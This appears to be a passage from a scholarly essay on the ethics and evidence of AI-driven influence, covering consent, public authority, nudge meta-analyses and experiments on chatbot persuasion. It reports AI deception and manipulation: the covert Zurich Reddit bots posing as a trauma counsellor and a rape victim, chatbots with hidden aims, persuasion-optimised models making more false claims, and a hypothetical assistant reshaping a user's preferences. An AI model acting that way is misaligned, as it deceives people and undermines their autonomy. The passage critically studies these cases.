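A better defence of Facebook than its policy document is that it constantly tested changes to its ranking, so a week with some posts missing was hardly unusual. But people who accept a ranking algorithm expect it to pick posts they would want to see, and in this experiment Facebook altered the feed to find out whether that would change users' emotions. Users had at most accepted filtering for a different goal. The tiny effect doesn't excuse Facebook either, because nobody could have known how small it would be before running the experiment.

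### The covert AI comments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

The summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version learned from earlier replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.

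The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that had not been deleted. The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third version's 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' replies. Profiling people therefore made almost no difference to the success rate. The comparison with human replies is less clear, because ordinary users choose which posts to answer and the analysis excluded over half of the posts the AI system answered.

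Many of the AI replies also contained lies. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless, so they had approved these personas.

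The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but said the importance of the topic justified it. They described the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They also argued that a study with consent can't show how people react when they don't know somebody is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with a real propagandist. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes them as saying "an unaware setting was necessary".

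Their point about the forum is an appeal to consent, and it has some force because the posters had agreed to have their views challenged. But the forum banned undisclosed AI, and asking for arguments doesn't mean agreeing to be lied to about who is making them.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told members in April 2025 and said they would have refused permission. Trust was a theme in the roughly 1,500 comments that followed, and one moderator told The Washington Post that he felt violated. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands.

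The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that an ethics committee had given them nonbinding advice in 2024 to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The researchers maintained that the committee had approved their approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical.

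In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may go without consent. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify this. The researchers must also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made the Reddit study too risky to qualify.

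Later experiments suggest that the researchers may have had another method. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people gave informed consent without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and a session corrected false claims before participants left.

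General consent can therefore allow a good deal of secrecy. The Zurich researchers' concern about realism is still valid, because Velez and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the study may have made their participants harder to persuade. This concern is a reason to accept a less realistic experiment, or to ask the moderators whether their members would tolerate a more realistic one.

### When the influence produces the approval

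People sometimes adapt their preferences to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster made Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the standard illustration of these adaptive preferences. An AI system can shape the circumstances that people adapt to. In a second version of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues imagine that her assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. If approval after the fact counted as consent, the assistant could obtain her consent by changing her preferences until she approved.

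One difficulty with counting only consent given in advance is that people often can't know what they are agreeing to. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a first child, change what people care about in ways they can't grasp beforehand. A strict rule favouring the earlier self would also count against a music course that taught a bored student to love opera.

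In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat her past, present and future selves as something like a group and give each one's values some weight. Alice's later contentment would then count, but so would her original request. This could help Alice if she is making the choice herself. It is less useful for restraining a system that can choose which future Alice will exist. It also requires comparing one self's satisfaction with another's, which was the doubtful step in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

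Other philosophers look at how the change came about. John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it, as long as nothing impaired her ability to reflect. Nora Ammann, who has written about AI systems changing people's values, likewise asks whether the process leaves people able to examine the change and redirect it. The music course passes, because the student can see what the teacher is doing, argue about it and quit. Alice's assistant fails if she would have objected once she learned why it was so reassuring.

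This seems the most promising answer, though the influence may also have changed what Alice thinks of such methods. An operator can reduce that risk by asking people at the start which kinds of change they would accept, and by explaining how the system worked before asking whether they approve of the result.

### People who never agreed

Even if everyone a system steers consented, that would leave out the people around them. Facebook didn't ask the friends whose posts it hid. The Zurich accounts replied to individual posters, but anyone reading the thread could see the replies. Sarah Gilbert, a research director at Cornell University quoted by Retraction Watch, said the study had harmed the forum because members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. An individual poster could not have consented to that harm on behalf of the other members.

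A defender can answer that nearly every agreement affects outsiders. If Omar gives up tennis for running, his tennis partner loses out but has no right to stop him. On this view, Omar's consent settles only whether the app has wronged Omar, and other people's complaints depend on how badly the app affects them. This limit is sensible, but it means an operator can have everyone's consent and still act wrongly.

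Hurst suggests asking whoever looks after a community for consent, as researchers ask a school's administration before they study its pupils. On r/changemyview, the moderators could have filled this role. A video app with a billion users has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps a public authority.

### Many small agreements

Suppose a chatbot company offers a discount to users who let the chatbot occasionally argue for a policy the company favours. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of this moved people's attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, so a user might reasonably take the discount. Yet the researchers warn that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Each user would have accepted a trivial influence on herself, but together they would have given the company some power over who governs people who have never used its chatbot. A user who disliked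 this could refuse the discount, but the company would have almost as much power without her.

Newspapers also gain political influence from millions of willing readers, and few people think they need permission from those who don't read them, so power built on free choices isn't always objectionable. However, rivals can read and answer a newspaper's editorials, whereas the chatbot's arguments would be spread across private conversations. Many countries also limit how much of the press one owner may control, even when readers are satisfied. Individual consent can make each of the company's messages permissible without giving the company a right to the political influence it gains from all of them together.

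### What patients and viewers have agreed to

A plain flu reminder hardly needs consent, and a patient who gives her pharmacy a phone number for health reminders has agreed to something very close to one. But she hasn't agreed to let an algorithm study her reactions and find out that guilt works on her. The agency could ask, "May we test different reminders and send you the kind that works best, including ones that may make you feel guilty?" Anyone who declined or didn't answer would get the plain reminder. The programme would lose little by asking. Ruth's guilt message would wrong her only if she hadn't said yes.

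Someone who opens a video app has agreed to let it suggest things to watch. If she knows that it ranks videos by how long they will keep her watching, and she prefers that to a feed of channels she follows, she has no complaint about an evening of well-chosen videos. But she hasn't agreed to let the app keep her up after she meant to sleep. If she has set it to stop at eleven, she has made a small Ulysses contract, a commitment meant to bind her later self, and an app that then tempts her to override the limit is acting against the clearest consent she has given.

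On this view, most feeds do worse than the flu messages, because their operators rely on terms of service when they should ask people directly whether they agree to be influenced. The company could ask as easily as the agency could, but it earns money from hours that many viewers would refuse to give if asked.

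## The view that steering is a form of power that needs public authority

The fourth view holds that an operator needs a right to steer a population, as a government needs a right to govern, and that users can't give it that right by consenting individually. Even if the video company asked all its viewers for consent and they agreed, it would still decide which songs, products and politicians a large part of the population comes across, and nobody outside the company would have a say.

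### From individual complaints to collective ones

Benn and Lazar reach this view by examining three common complaints about Automated Influence, concerning privacy, exploitation and manipulation. They think each complaint is fairly weak when one user makes it on her own behalf, but much stronger when a whole society makes it.

If a service infers a listener's sexuality from her music and browsing, she might object that the data is hers and that she never agreed to this use of it. But she and the service produced the record together, and the inference also relies on a model trained on data about many other people, which she has no right to control. The complaint about exploitation faces a similar difficulty, because one person's clicks are worth almost nothing, so she is hardly cheated when she exchanges them for a free service. Benn and Lazar compare the company to a collector who buys the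 pieces of a priceless jigsaw from their many owners and then has to pay to have it assembled.

Together, though, the users have produced something very valuable, and the companies alone decide how to use it. Benn and Lazar give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when location data from phones could have helped explain how the virus spread. Executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health. This did little harm to any single phone owner, but it took away a decision that the public would normally make through its representatives.

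### Stochastic manipulation

Benn and Lazar's argument about manipulation has the same structure. A targeted advertisement rarely changes what a particular person does, and when it does, the result is usually a slightly different purchase. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has a small chance of changing what any one person does but a sizeable effect on a group.

In a hypothetical election with ten million voters, candidate A is on course to beat candidate B by 5,050,000 votes to 4,950,000. An operator who favours B sends messages that move 100,000 voters, or 1% of the electorate, from A to B. B now wins by the same margin. Each of A's supporters had only about a 2% chance of switching, and 99% of all voters did what they would have done anyway. The 1% effect is invented, but the example shows how an influence that hardly anyone would notice can change who governs.

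Benn and Lazar argue that the operator wrongs each of these voters only slightly. They think manipulation wrongs people partly by reducing their autonomy and partly by showing them disrespect, and that an attempt shows less disrespect when it will probably fail. Suppose a manipulator is almost certain to succeed with Beth, and also tries to manipulate a hundred strangers, each of whom is very unlikely to fall for it. Only Carl does. A failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one, so if the manipulator wronged Carl as badly as Beth, the other 99 strangers would have nearly as serious a complaint as Beth does. They find that implausible and conclude that Carl's complaint must be weaker than Beth's.

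This reasoning applies better to a manipulator with a few targets than to an operator with millions. If the voters respond independently, the number who switch will almost certainly fall within about 1,000 of the expected 100,000. The operator can therefore predict the total closely without knowing which voters will switch. A factory owner who expects the factory's smoke to make one neighbour in fifty ill can't excuse it by saying that each illness was unlikely. Benn and Lazar could accept this and still hold that the main problem, which the voters' individual complaints leave out, is that a few people were able to decide an election.

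Benn and Lazar also describe a harm that targeted messages can do even if they don't work. People tend to believe that such messages influence others but not themselves. Someone who thinks an algorithm has programmed her opponents has little reason to argue with them in good faith. The companies could say how well the messages work, but they mostly keep that knowledge to themselves. Benn and Lazar compare this to a town where something in the water may be affecting people's minds, and only one private company can test it.

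### Hypernudges

A speed hump slows every driver in the same way, including the driver of an ambulance. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, contrasts it with Google Maps, which works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice. She calls such a system a hypernudge, a nudge that uses networked data to keep adjusting what it shows each person, based on that person's responses and on trends across the population. The system also sends data back to the operator, who can use it for other purposes.

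Scale matters as much as precision. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a single change to Facebook's feed can affect millions of people. Yeung reports that Facebook typically changed its ranking algorithm two or three times a week. These changes are harder for the people affected to identify and contest than a speed hump, which residents can see and ask the council to remove.

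Yeung doubts that notices and consent forms can make this power legitimate. She discusses what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls digital gerrymandering, in which a platform uses its feed to influence how people vote. Suppose Facebook said in its terms that its algorithm encouraged users to favour the candidates Facebook favoured. A user who read this and kept using Facebook might have given up her right not to be deceived. But hardly anyone reads such terms, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year.

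Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she argues from how they work and does not measure their effects. If the case for public authority rests on how powerful hypernudges are, someone has to measure those effects.

### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power* (2022), give a formula for performative power, a platform's ability to change people's behaviour:

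P = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

Here *U* is the set of people who use the service, and *F* is the set of changes the firm could make. For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) is what they do now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what they would do if the firm made change *f*. The formula takes the expected distance (E) between the two, to allow for chance, and averages it over all users. "Sup" (supremum) means the largest average effect that any change in *F* could have.

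Suppose an app has three viewers, who watch for 60, 40 and 20 minutes a day. One new ranking would change these times to 80, 50 and 20 minutes, an average change of 10 minutes. Another would change them to 30, 70 and 20 minutes, an average change of 20 minutes. If these are the only options, the app's performative power is the larger average, 20 minutes. The second ranking leaves total viewing at 120 minutes, so a company that tracked only the total would see no effect.

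Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an investigator can put a lower bound on a firm's power by measuring the effect of any one change, because the firm's most effective option must do at least as much. The reminders that raised booster uptake at CVS by 1.05 percentage points therefore show that the chain's power over this behaviour was at least 0.0105, counting a booster as 1 and no booster as 0. *Performative Power* applies the same reasoning to search advertising, where moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained 0.0048 clicks per showing. That is a 21% increase over the second slot's usual rate, or 48,000 extra clicks over ten million showings.

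Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search without the search companies' help. They built a browser extension, which 85 people installed and used while searching as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and randomly chose whether to leave it unchanged, swap two results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. The researchers recorded which position people clicked but not what they searched for. They collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 for analysis, nearly all of them from Google.

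When the extension moved the top Google result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages that had a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and advertisements and boxes appeared above the results. In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average.

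The researchers based the study on a real dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment shows that such changes can redirect a great deal of traffic. The researchers approached participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, although the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain. Clicks are also much easier to influence than votes or decisions about vaccines, because people who search want the results sorted for them and have good reason to start at the top.

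Such measurements are still rare. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, finds that most proposed remedies have been tested only in theoretical models or on artificial data, and it calls for more work on governance. Measurement also can't settle who should hold the power. For example, a public library that rearranged its shelves would have some performative power, but few people would want to take it away.

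### Power under the control of those it affects

In political philosophy, republicans understand freedom as not living under someone else's uncontrolled power. On this view a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, Schmidt (2017) applies this idea to nudging in *The Power to Nudge*. He says that A has "alien control" over B when A has power to influence B's life and B doesn't control that power.

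Interference doesn't make a person unfree if she controls it. In an example Schmidt takes from Pettit, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet but can get it back at a day's notice. The partner restricts the man's choices, but on terms the man sets. He would not have this control if he merely consented to the lock and then lost any say over the key. Likewise, citizens who authorise a nudge must be able to keep controlling it after it begins.

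Control doesn't require constant attention. A rider who lets a horse go its own way is still in control if she would pull on the reins when it turned in a direction she disliked. Schmidt thinks not everyone has to notice every nudge, as long as a watchful person could detect it with reasonable effort and understand its purpose. He points out that few shoppers know how farm subsidies affect the price of their vegetables, but they can find out and vote accordingly. He argues that the power to nudge isn't alien control if governments make nudges this transparent and keep them under democratic control.

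Schmidt then applies the argument to private companies, which already nudge people in ways that the public neither sees nor controls. Public nudges can sometimes limit these companies' power, so someone who worries about domination may have reason to want democratic governments to nudge more.

His defence fits a default that is the same for everybody better than it fits a personalised algorithm, because even a watchful patient can't see what the system sends to other people. To pass the republican test, an agency would have to publish what the system sends to different groups and keep that information up to date as the algorithm learns. Someone would also need the authority to stop the system.

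In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) extends these concerns beyond nudging. He calls search engines, social networks, online marketplaces and chatbots "algorithmic intermediaries" because they pass messages and actions between people and can reshape those people's relationships in the process. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) thinks one of Lazar's most important insights is that designing and managing such systems is a form of governing. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* notes that AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI (2025) also hope to become platforms, which would put them in a similar position.

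Lazar argues that those who hold this power can exercise it properly if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. By these standards, the health ministry with the false warning about shortages didn't follow legitimate procedures. The video company's flu reminder was honest, but if the company operates on a scale that amounts to governing, it lacks the authority to do so.

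### Where authority could come from

A legislature can give a health agency the power to promote vaccination, set limits on how it does so and let the courts enforce those limits. Companies also operate under law, but being allowed to run a business doesn't give them a mandate to govern. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen aims other than independent advice that may guide a platform's recommendations, including selling its own products, keeping users dependent on its services and spreading an ideology. They find that the European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts some of these practices but doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. Users often can't tell whether an item is at the top because it is relevant or because somebody paid to put it there.

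The freedom to leave reduces an operator's power. In Hardt and colleagues' mathematical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can personalise its decisions, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. Real services are seldom perfect substitutes, since a user who leaves may lose touch with her friends. Benn and Lazar worry that competition could even make things worse, because smaller companies would lower their standards to compete for attention. Even when leaving is easy, it protects only the person who leaves, so the freedom to leave can't give an operator the authority to influence elections, which affect everybody.

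People can't contest a system unless they know what it does. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how large platforms constantly run experiments on engagement and advertising but rarely let academics use the same tools. Researchers who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, for example, did so through a partnership with Meta. The browser extension shows that outsiders can measure some effects without a platform's permission, though it could only rearrange what Google had already sent. An auditor with legal access could also compare the effects of different objectives. An audit gives the public the information it needs to control an operator, but someone other than the auditor must have the power to act on it.

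A vote on the goal comes closest to conferring authority directly. LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018) reports that in February 2018 the upper house of the Dutch parliament voted by 38 to 36 to register citizens as organ donors unless they opt out. The decision's many opponents could see what parliament had chosen and could campaign to reverse it. A vote to let an algorithm "increase organ donation" would have settled much less, because it would have left the means to the algorithm. A useful vote on steering would have to cover the measure the system optimises, the methods it may not use and the date its permission expires.

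### Asking people what a system should aim for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment that tried to build majority approval into an AI system's objective. Groups of four people played an online investment game for money. Players received unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them according to some rule. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes.

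New groups of people played under the AI system's rule and under a rule designed by humans, then voted between them. The human rules included dividing the money equally, in proportion to the amount each player had put in, and in proportion to the fraction of their own money each player had put in. The AI system's rule won a majority against each of the three. It reduced the initial inequality by rewarding people who gave a large part of what they had, and it returned little to those who contributed little.

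The experiment showed that a system can find a policy that most people prefer to familiar alternatives. But winning a vote among players doesn't make a rule fair to the minority, and in the unequal games one of the four players started with more than the other three. Koster and colleagues discussed the danger of a tyranny of the majority and said they were not proposing government by AI. The system's only way to win votes was to change how it shared out the money. If it had been able to talk to the players or choose their news, changing their minds might have been easier than designing a better rule.

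AI developers and platforms have since asked the public about real products. In late 2022 Meta brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their judgements with its published rules of behaviour, and adopted only some of the changes they suggested.

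Such exercises can show where a company's rules differ from what people want. They confer little authority, because the company chooses the question and the participants and can ignore the answer. A parliament that asked for comments on its laws but never faced elections would have the same problem. These companies also asked mainly how their products should behave and left open what the business should maximise. A video company could ask a representative group of its users whether the feed should maximise viewing time, and agree in advance to follow the answer.

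### Whether governments would be worse

Benn and Lazar say that giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even less attractive than leaving it with the technology companies. Governments can already tax, police and imprison people. They also govern territories, while online services cross borders, and democratic governments have often handled technology badly. Benn and Lazar think a central authority that sets common standards would solve many of these problems, but they warn that an illegitimate one would lead to "digital authoritarianism". They call for new ways for people to govern their digital lives together.

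This is a good reason not to let ministers run the feed, but a weaker reason to leave the company alone, because different bodies can set the goal, operate the system and check the results. A legislature could forbid platforms to reward their algorithms for viewing after a user's chosen bedtime, and it wouldn't need to see what anyone watches. An independent auditor could test whether companies comply, and users could take violations to court. In the vaccination programme, the agency needs to know how many people responded to each message but doesn't need their browsing history. Dividing the work this way makes abuse harder, although a government that controls the courts and the auditor could still get around these checks.

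### Whether a steered public can give a mandate

Public authority is supposed to come from the people, but a system that steers the people may also influence what they authorise. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains that manipulation is a serious problem for democracies because it appears to undermine the consent on which their legitimacy depends. If a feed has influenced its users for ten years to like it, their vote in its favour may show only that the influence succeeded. The same problem arises when an assistant changes a person's preferences until she approves of it, but approval by public vote would also bind everyone else.

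Parties, newspapers, churches and schools all shape what voters want, and if that invalidated their votes, no government would be legitimate. Legitimacy depends more on whether people can hear from rivals and change their minds, and whether an operator controls the debate about its own power. A company damages the mandate it seeks if it promotes arguments for its preferred rules to millions of users before a vote on those rules.

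It would help to hold the vote before the system starts and to let permission lapse unless voters renew it. The operator could also leave a random group of users with an unoptimised feed for several months before each renewal. If this group voted very differently from everyone else, the feed would probably have influenced the result. The test would miss influence that spreads through conversation between the groups, and it would come too late for people the system had already changed. Voters would still learn more about the feed than they know about any existing one.

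### Who may run the flu messages and the feed

The vaccination programme can meet this standard fairly easily. An elected legislature can authorise a health agency to promote flu shots, the agency can publish its messages and its reward, and patients can complain, opt out or vote for a government that would end the programme. This authority covers only the promotion of flu shots, so it would not allow pharmacies to use the same algorithm to sell vitamins, or the governing party to use it to identify which patients would vote for the party. The agency also needs to supervise the algorithm closely enough to know what it is sending, because otherwise nobody accountable to the public is in charge of it.

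The video company has no comparable authority, but how much it needs depends on how much power it has. A small service for sailing films, with several rivals and no influence on public debate, needs no more permission than a bookshop does. A company whose ranking affects what much of the population knows about a war or an election is doing something closer to governing, and its users' consent doesn't give it the right to do that alone. The complaint is that it can change its goal tomorrow, for millions of people, without having to explain the change to anyone who could stop it, even if it wrongs nobody when it recommends a good film.

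## How strong the influence is, and whether disclosure weakens it

All four views of steering depend on empirical claims. A defender of the welfare view has to show that a message does enough good to be worth sending, and the case for public authority is weaker if operators have little power. Critics of hidden influence, and regulators who want to address it with an on-screen notice, assume that people resist an influence better once they know about it. Researchers have tested these assumptions in studies of nudges and, more recently, of AI chatbots.

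### How much nudges do

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. This means that the average outcomes of people who were nudged and people who weren't differed by 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Dung (2025) quotes a comparison between an effect of this size and a treatment that raises people's IQ by six and a half points.

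Published studies may not be a fair sample, however. If researchers write up only the trials that worked, the published average will be too high even if every paper is honest. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. They calculated that the true average might be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and only 0.08 if it was severe, but they based their conclusions on the uncorrected 0.43.

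Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines many statistical models, giving the most weight to those that predict the data best. Some models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others use the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The average effect fell to 0.04 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.14).

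The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and for nudges as a whole it was 0.95, so the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. When the researchers used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the data favored an effect by about three to one. For nudges that work by providing information, the data favored no average effect by 34 to one.

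DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by using trials that nobody had selected for publication. Two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for federal and local government, gave them the records of every trial since 2015. The researchers compared 126 of these trials with 26 from academic journals.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
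| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The size of the groups explains much of the gap. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is about one point, such a trial will usually find nothing significant, and any significant estimate it does produce will be far too high. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics write up and publish only about one in ten trials without significant results. Correcting for this brings the academic average down to 3.2 points. The nudge units also relied more on letters and emails and less on personal contact, which may account for part of the difference.

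The two papers estimate nearly the same effect, although one concludes that there is no evidence for nudging and the other that nudges have an effect that is "sizable and highly statistically significant". A rise from 17.2% to 18.6% is a *d* of about 0.05 by a standard conversion, and Maier and colleagues estimated 0.04. The remaining dispute is whether it is worthwhile to change the behaviour of one extra person in seventy. It often is, since adding a sentence to a letter costs almost nothing, but that sentence is unlikely to transform a population's behaviour.

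An average is also a poor guide to any particular nudge because it is at best the centre of a wide spread of effects, as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out. DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, which the nudge units had almost never been able to try. One such change, automatic enrolment, raised membership of one retirement plan by 37 percentage points. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the Mertens data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism. They think some nudges may work very well, but that research has barely identified when they do.

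This uncertainty gives large AI operators an advantage. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses and found no reliable way to identify the successful nudges. A bandit algorithm can try them all and keep what works, without identifying the successful ones beforehand. But it needs enough data to distinguish messages that work from those that did well by chance. When the effects are a point or two, that takes many thousands of people, which a pharmacy chain or a video platform has but a local clinic doesn't.

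### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations, in which the model could answer objections, were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

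The researchers then turned some of these chatbots into full steering systems. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and made one small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Models that commercial developers had already trained heavily gained much less.

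Presenting a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. The more checkable claims a strategy led the models to make, the more persuasive it was.

When the best version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, because a model that the researchers instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one that simply gave information. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims. An operator who rewards a chatbot for changing minds may therefore get a less truthful chatbot without asking for lies.

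A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. When 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

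The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, whereas the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

These results are only partly reassuring for anyone who thinks influence should go through people's reasoning. Giving evidence is the standard example of rational persuasion, but the participants could hardly tell good evidence from bad. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and a chatbot's share of false claims had almost no relation to people's sense that it had made things up. Few people could check all 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour. Someone who changes her mind because there seem to be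 so many reasons is still reasoning, but the speed of the conversation has made her reasoning unreliable. Klenk's account of careless influence fits this case well, because the system picks replies by their predicted effect and not by whether the reasons in them are any good.

### Facts or personal targeting

Personalising messages made little difference to how persuasive AI was in two studies, although fears about AI persuasion have often centred on messages designed for one person's weak points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising their chatbots, including training them on people's demographics, politics and explanations of their own views. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Profiling also made almost no difference in the covert experiment on Reddit.

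Other evidence suggests that targeting has a larger effect. In debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025, GPT-4 was much more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few demographic facts about the person it was debating. But this comparison measures the AI's general skill along with the effect of targeting. The British experiments isolate the effect of personalisation better, and they are far larger.

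Personal data also did little to improve predictions of how far people's beliefs would move. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. For some, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making them dependent on it or getting them to spend money. Four language models then used the transcripts to predict how far each person's belief had moved. Their predictions correlated at roughly 0.4 with the real changes, whether or not the models were also given the person's demographics and personality scores.

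Shen and colleagues tested existing tools for detecting manipulative language on the same conversations. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. The tools may still be good at detecting manipulative wording, which is their intended purpose. But an auditor who used them to search for harm could pass a chatbot that changes people's beliefs without sounding manipulative, or fail one whose manipulative wording has no effect.

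Personal data may still matter, because the experiments on political issues tested tailored arguments but not the choice of whom to approach and when. A video company that can identify the viewers who find it hardest to stop at one in the morning doesn't need to tailor anything to them, because the ordinary next video will keep them watching. In the experiments with simulated users, the chatbot also learned to identify the few users on whom a harmful reply would work.

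### From opinions to choices

People give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, so a change of opinion may not lead to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also tests persuasion with real money. Participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject.

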